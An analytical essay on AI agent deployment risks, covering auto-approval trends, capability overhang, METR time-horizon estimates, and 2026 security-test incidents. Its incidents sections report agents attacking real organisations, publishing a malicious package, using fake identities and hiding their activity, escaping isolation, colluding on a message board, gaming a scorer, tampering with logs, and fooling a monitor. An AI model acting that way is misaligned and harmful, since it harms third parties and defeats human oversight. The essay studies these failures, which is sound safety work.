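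Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to work that takes many calls, such as coding. People can test code and usually undo a bad change, so the share of irreversible actions might be higher if each deployment counted equally.

### What a smooth total can hide

The rise in auto-approval from 20% to 40% of sessions could mean that every user gradually came to use it twice as often. Or, out of 100 users, 20 could have always used it while another 20 switched, each at a different time, from manually approving every action to manually approving none. Both would produce the same smooth curve, but in the second case each user's switch was abrupt. If an agent takes one action every ten seconds, a 45-minute turn contains 270 actions, and a user who has just switched may go from checking all of them to checking none.

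It is even possible that few users changed at all. The curve covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have auto-approved more from the start. Anthropic describes the trend as trust building up steadily, which is plausible, but an average across users grouped by experience can't show whether individual users became more trusting.

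Deployment can change gradually across many companies but abruptly at each one. Suppose 1,000 companies use an agent to draft replies to customers, and each week five of them connect it to the systems that send the replies and pay refunds. The share of companies with connected agents rises by only half a percentage point a week, but at each of the five, the agent suddenly gains the power to take irreversible actions. If its learned goal conflicts with the intended one mainly on refunds, the share of conflicting decisions and the stakes jump at the same time.

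Developers may not see this in their data at first. To protect privacy, Anthropic omits any kind of task that too few customers perform from its map of risk and autonomy. The rule is reasonable, but it would exclude a risky new use that a single company has just started. That company's actions would count toward the overall rate of irreversible actions but would barely change it.

When deployments jump at different times, a failure at one company can warn the others. If an agent pays the wrong refunds at the first company, that company suffers a sudden loss, but the developer may be able to correct the agent before the other 999 connect their own systems. The warning only helps if the company reports the failure and the developer recognizes that others could have the same problem. It helps much less if all the deployments change at once, for example because a product update turns on auto-approval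 by default.

Anthropic could learn a lot about the size of individual steps because it can follow users across Claude Code sessions. For each account, it could measure the largest weekly change in the share of actions the user approved, and how many actions the agent then took before someone intervened. It could also check whether people return to approving each action when they connect a new tool. If most do, the shift is more gradual than the auto-approval figures suggest.

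### Capability that people don't yet use

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of the software tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes.

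Anthropic acknowledges that these figures aren't directly comparable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert, not by how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent five times as fast would finish a five-hour task in an hour, which isn't much longer than 42 minutes. The median turn, at 45 seconds, is much further below what the models can do, but many turns are short because the user wanted something small.

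Experience inside Anthropic gives the idea some support. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on staff members' hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the models were also improving during those months, so the figures don't show how much freedom staff could safely have given Claude Code in August.

An overhang allows fast change because people can use existing capability without waiting for a new model. Training a model takes months, and the developer normally tests it before release, but a customer can turn on auto-approval or give an agent a password in a few minutes. Staged release may not catch these changes, since its reviews happen when a model moves to a new stage, and here only the model's situation changes. Once one company has shown that giving agents more autonomy or access saves money, competition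 could also lead many others to do it at about the same time.

Some of the apparent overhang may be justified caution. Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its capability index, as Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Unlike most real work, METR's tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can check. A model that can do half of them may be far too unreliable to work alone in an office.

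If people limit their use of agents because the agents are unreliable, a small improvement could lead to a large change in use. Suppose many companies will let an agent work unsupervised once it gets 99% of tasks right. A model that improves from 98.5% to 99% has barely changed, but all those companies may now give it new permissions. The length of the longest turns in Claude Code rose smoothly across model releases, which suggests that no such jump had happened there by early 2026. One could still happen in fields where companies have barely begun to use agents.

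### How large the gap might be

Recent task-length estimates suggest that capability has grown quickly, but they are too imprecise to show the size of the overhang. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its lower end is barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5, so the true change could have been a large jump or almost nothing.

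The difficulty is a shortage of very long tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

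The growth rate of the 50% time horizon is more certain than any single estimate of the horizon. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record and every 130.8 days since 2023. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The size of an overhang depends on the horizons, so it is also uncertain.

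Ability can grow in unequal steps even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

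### Slow organizations and fast models

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society more than progress in capabilities will. Its example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. An earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, makes a similar argument and says that safety-critical uses lag decades behind innovation.

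If they are right, the average situation of AI systems across the economy will change slowly, and many of the most dangerous uses will come late. This supports the view that failures will appear early, because developers would have years of experience with less dangerous uses. But slow change across the economy can consist of sudden changes in individual organizations. A hospital might spend three years deciding whether to use an agent and then connect it to every patient's records in one night.

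Kapoor and colleagues expect the models themselves to keep improving quickly, although they see a growing gap in AI's performance between tasks with easily checked results and open-ended tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that AI agents produced.

The evidence for fast progress includes the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same material from the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in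 natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between) fell by about 2% a year until February 2026 and 14% a year afterwards.

It is less clear why this happened or whether it will last. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the record shows a company catching up, not necessarily a lasting increase in speed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the researcher Toby Ord worries about a measurement error. Mowshowitz doubts there was one but points out that OpenAI admits it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

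Pretraining loss is also a poor guide to what people do with a model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while later training greatly improved its models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

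Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indices, ECI and MCI, have stayed on trend despite the faster fall in loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

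METR also examined progress at Anthropic and concluded that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can't fully check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

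Faster progress leaves less time for corrections, though it does not by itself change anyone's permissions. Suppose developers need four months to find and repair a fault that appears at a new level of ability. They finish in time if the next level arrives after six months, but not if progress doubles in speed and it arrives after three.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree not to train models past certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor them well enough. Such limits could slow the arrival of new capabilities, but they wouldn't stop companies from giving existing models more freedom. Anthropic has also warned that developers might respond by getting more out of reinforcement learning.

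Usage data published after the February study suggest that software developers have adopted agents quickly. A later analysis by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a similar surge among OpenAI's own researchers. These figures don't measure how many actions users approve or how much damage an agent could do, but more use does increase the number of decisions an agent makes before developers can retrain it.

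Adoption may be slower in law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's work can take as much expertise as doing it. If models keep improving in the meantime, the overhang in those fields will grow. A bank that waits several years before letting agents make payments may start with a very capable system and large sums, without first seeing a weaker agent make small mistakes with small sums. It could still learn from other banks' mistakes if those banks reported them.

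## The security-test incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each reported that their AI agents had attacked real people and organisations during security tests. Most of these tests were meant to involve only simulated targets, so the move to real ones was an abrupt, unplanned shift. This is the clearest real case of such a shift because long records of the agents' written reasoning and actions survive.

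The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent tries to break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Developers use them to find out how dangerous a model could be if misused, so they switch off the filters that normally block hacking. In a closed simulation the agent can only damage a fictional company, but the same behavior becomes more dangerous as soon as the agent has an internet connection.

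### An open connection at Anthropic

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. An outside company, Irregular, built the test environments. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies left a connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

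Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company it had to attack shared a name with a real one. When the simulated target proved too difficult, the model found the real company online and broke in. In all four runs, it eventually recognized that the systems were real but carried on. It took login details and gained access to several hundred rows of customer data.

Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, planned to publish a malicious package in a public software library, expecting the fictional company to install it. Early in the run it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. It worked hard to open an account with the library, at one point looking for money to pay for a phone number. The package was available for less than an hour, but 15 outside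 systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. It mistook the systems that installed the package for scripted characters in the exercise.

The third model, which Anthropic used only for research, lost access to its target partway through the test. It spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, concluded that this internet was a complete replica, and broke into an unrelated company's system. Much later it recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of bounds and stopped.

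Anthropic saw some grounds for optimism because this was the newest of the three models, but the stop may have been lucky. When Anthropic later replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the chances were not independent, it might have continued indefinitely.

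Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but a fault in the test software kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it broke into an outside party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise, and read one person's private information.

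### A closed environment at OpenAI

Anthropic had begun its review because of a larger incident that OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July. OpenAI's models were taking a difficult hacking test called ExploitGym in an environment without direct internet access. They escaped through previously unknown flaws, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's solutions. As in the tree-chopping game, the agents' own skill caused the distribution shift.

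The agents also worked together, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. According to a summary of the same title by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They spent the following days trying to get the scoring software to accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

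This effort was unnecessary. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents already had the right flag but had read online that the scorer also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

Impossible tasks played a large part in the incident. None of OpenAI's models had previously solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a previously solved one.

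The agents behaved in different ways. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but continued. A second hesitated until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Some called the activity unethical and left, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

### An open connection by design

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, concerns a test in which AISI gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations.

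In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it says several cases came close to causing harm. Anthropic's September finding that Claude never tried to conceal evidence does not cover this episode, because it is limited to the four incidents in Irregular's environments.

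### Rare overall, common in the new setting

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the total presumably includes many runs in which the model never went online. In AISI's test, where every run had a connection, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. The tasks were different, so the gap between one in 23,500 and 21% doesn't measure the effect of the connection alone.

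The overall failure rate is the chance of reaching the new setting multiplied by the chance of failing there. Suppose a model reaches real systems in one run out of 10,000 and attacks them in 80% of those runs. Reviewers who look at every run will find one attack per 12,500 runs. If someone then connects every run to real systems, the model will attack in 80% of them, although the model hasn't changed.

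To estimate the second factor, Anthropic built a simulation in which the model could get the flag only by going outside the stated limits of the exercise. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something like plant malicious code, deceive a person or break into an outside system. Out of 150 runs, the severely harmful share was 82% for Mythos 5, 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. Five other models ranged from 12% to 39%.

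These rates probably overestimate how often models would behave badly in a fixed environment, because an AI auditor adjusted the simulation to draw out bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often models face an impossible task and unclear permissions in real work. The comparison between models is more informative, and it doesn't support the suggestion in Anthropic's July report that more advanced models respond better. Opus 4.7, the older model that had knowingly attacked a real company, acted harmfully in 22% of runs.

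### A change of diagnosis

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had instructions to attack, and those same instructions wrongly stated that they were offline. These exercises normally include realistic details, so a target's realistic appearance is not clear proof that it is real.

By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had added two alignment problems to the operational one. The company's September report calls them biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic also said it should not have used what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

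Much of the evidence for this change comes from the Mythos 5 run. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of information from the run in isolation, and these copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly stated this in its reasoning for about 1%. Anthropic also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect anything real. Shortly after it had settled on its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might, but almost none did by the time it published the package. So the model seems to have chosen the plan while it could still recognize the danger, then stopped recognizing it as the run continued.

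Neither problem was new. In an earlier business test, Claude Fable 5 had described price-fixing as unethical and then found excuses to join in. But Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed anything this severe, because none had given the model both conflicting evidence about whether its situation was real and a task with no permitted solution.

The two diagnoses are compatible. As Anthropic still says, the incidents would not have happened if the connection had been closed. A better-behaved model would have stopped when it found the connection open.

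### False belief, missing limits or a learned goal

Biased reasoning describes what the models did but doesn't fully explain it. They may have attacked real systems because they honestly mistook them for simulations, because nobody had told them where to stop, or because training had given them a task-completion goal that went further than their developers intended. Anthropic's replays partly distinguish between these explanations.

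A false belief alone does not explain the attacks. If the model had merely lacked information, it would have stopped to check once it strongly suspected that its target was real. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run from just before the model committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, roughly as often as before. Only an outright statement that the system was on the public internet made it abandon its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

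Belief had a larger effect on the research model's behavior. The model backed off in every replay when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real, and in none when the inserted statement was that everything was simulated. A false belief that the target was simulated explains little of the OpenAI agents' behavior, because some of them wrote that they were attacking an outside company.

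Missing limits best explain Opus 4.7's behavior. The model already believed the company was real, so adding a record that showed it was an established business barely changed how often the model acted against it (69% of replays without the record, 67% with it). A notice on the system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read data. A firmer note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

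Stated limits restrained Mythos 5 only briefly. A reminder to touch nothing outside the exercise stopped the model in 90% of replays when the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The original run lasted more than 1,800 actions, so a limit stated at the start might have had little effect by the end. The model also acted harmfully in 82% of runs in a simulation that did state limits. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, but it reports that some misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

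If training had taught the models to finish tasks by almost any means, the problem should appear in other kinds of work and change when the training changes, and it does. Anthropic gave models coding tasks that were unrelated to hacking and impossible to complete inside the permitted environment. Mythos 5 tried to get past the environment's boundary in 59% of runs, Sonnet 4.6 in 70% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

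Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It released the other version, which staff found more usable, and now calls this a mistake. In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it on a wider set of these exercises. The copy's average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released version, which was trained from the same copy without those exercises, scored about 4.1.

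Some results are evidence against a goal of finishing the task no matter what. When Anthropic offered the research model an explicit way out soon after its target disappeared, the model took it in every replay, and the early Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times. These two models may have kept going largely because they had no other option. Missing limits seem to explain most of what Opus 4.7 did, while an excessive drive to finish the task is the best single explanation for what Mythos 5 did. That drive also seems to have influenced what Mythos 5 accepted as true.

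### Was it goal misgeneralization?

Whether the incidents were cases of goal misgeneralization depends on whether training had rewarded the bad behaviour. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that training had reinforced this probing. The reward was therefore at least partly at fault.

In August, Anthropic reported an experiment that supports the same conclusion. The company deliberately trained a version of Opus on 80 environments in which a model could earn reward by cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, whereas eight ordinary Claude models never did.

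The case is less clear for Mythos 5, and Anthropic found no single root cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in 2% to 3% of its training episodes but did not become more common as training went on, so the reward doesn't seem to have consistently favoured them. In a small share of episodes, the model did something reckless, such as paying with a colleague's credit card, and justified it by saying, correctly, that the website was simulated. On those websites, a model that aimed to finish the task without harming real people would have acted the same way as one that aimed to finish it regardless of harm, so a proxy goal could have gone unnoticed. But some of these tasks had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable, so a bad reward may have contributed here too.

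Better experiments could help identify the cause. Most of Anthropic's replays changed one thing at a time and started partway through runs that already contained bad behaviour, which a model tends to continue. Researchers could instead start each run afresh and vary three things together: whether the model has clear proof that its targets are real, whether its limits stay in view throughout, and whether the task has a permitted solution. If proof alone stopped the harm, that would suggest the model had acted on a false belief. If visible limits alone stopped it, missing instructions would be the more likely explanation. If the harm continued despite both, but mainly on tasks with no permitted solution, the most likely cause would be a learned goal.

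To tell a misgeneralized goal from a bad reward, developers could repeat the training from an early copy of the model, with every known way of cheating removed but no exercises about boundaries added. If the model still attacked, a bad reward would be a less likely explanation.

No such experiment can use real targets, because of the safe-to-dangerous shift. In every harmful run of Anthropic's simulation, the model had correctly concluded that something about the situation was fake.

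### From observable to observed

Each failure was observable in the records from the moment an agent acted on a real system. The table shows when the behaviour began, when people noticed it and when the public learned of it.

| Incident | Began | Noticed | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | January | August | 9 September |
| Earliest of Anthropic's other three | April | 24 July | 30 July |
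| OpenAI agents reach the internet | 26 May | Late May by one team, 19 July by a security alert | 21 July |
| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | 4 August |

The victims did not reliably notice the break-ins either. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected them. Hugging Face did detect the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

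OpenAI had the best chance to correct the problem early. In late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and getting online. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal software service. The security team rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, but the people in charge did not know what the board was or why it mattered. They restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were communicating again. The independent investigators, METR and Redwood, could say little about the missed warning because OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports.

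Anthropic did not monitor the tests closely enough. It reviewed only a sample of the test records, usually afterward. Its July search missed a set of records that included the January incident. After finding that incident in August, Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as severe.

OpenAI estimates that its present automatic monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the monitor accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that it was in a simulation. It flagged about 50% when the written reasoning was removed. An AI reviewer that reads a system's reasoning can therefore repeat its mistake, even without having learned the same goal.

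Preventing this kind of harm requires interrupting the run, because retraining might have come too late even if someone had detected the attack quickly. Anthropic's seven runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each, so a model could begin and finish an attack before anyone could use the record to correct its behaviour.

### What the developers changed

All three organisations tightened their control of internet access and introduced monitoring that can intervene during a test. Anthropic now requires its testing partners to check that every task has a solution and to state what is out of bounds. They must phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may be false. At OpenAI, staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Anthropic and OpenAI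 are also training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible. In September, OpenAI's monitoring detected the isolation breach described earlier far sooner than it had detected the July attack.

More incidents came to light, some from outside hacking tests. On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune's October article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* described one case from July, in which the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police called the two-month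 delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

It is disputed whether training has fixed the underlying problem. On 23 October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside an independent report from AISI. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they differ on why newer models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. If it comes from test awareness, the newer models might still attack a target they believed was real.
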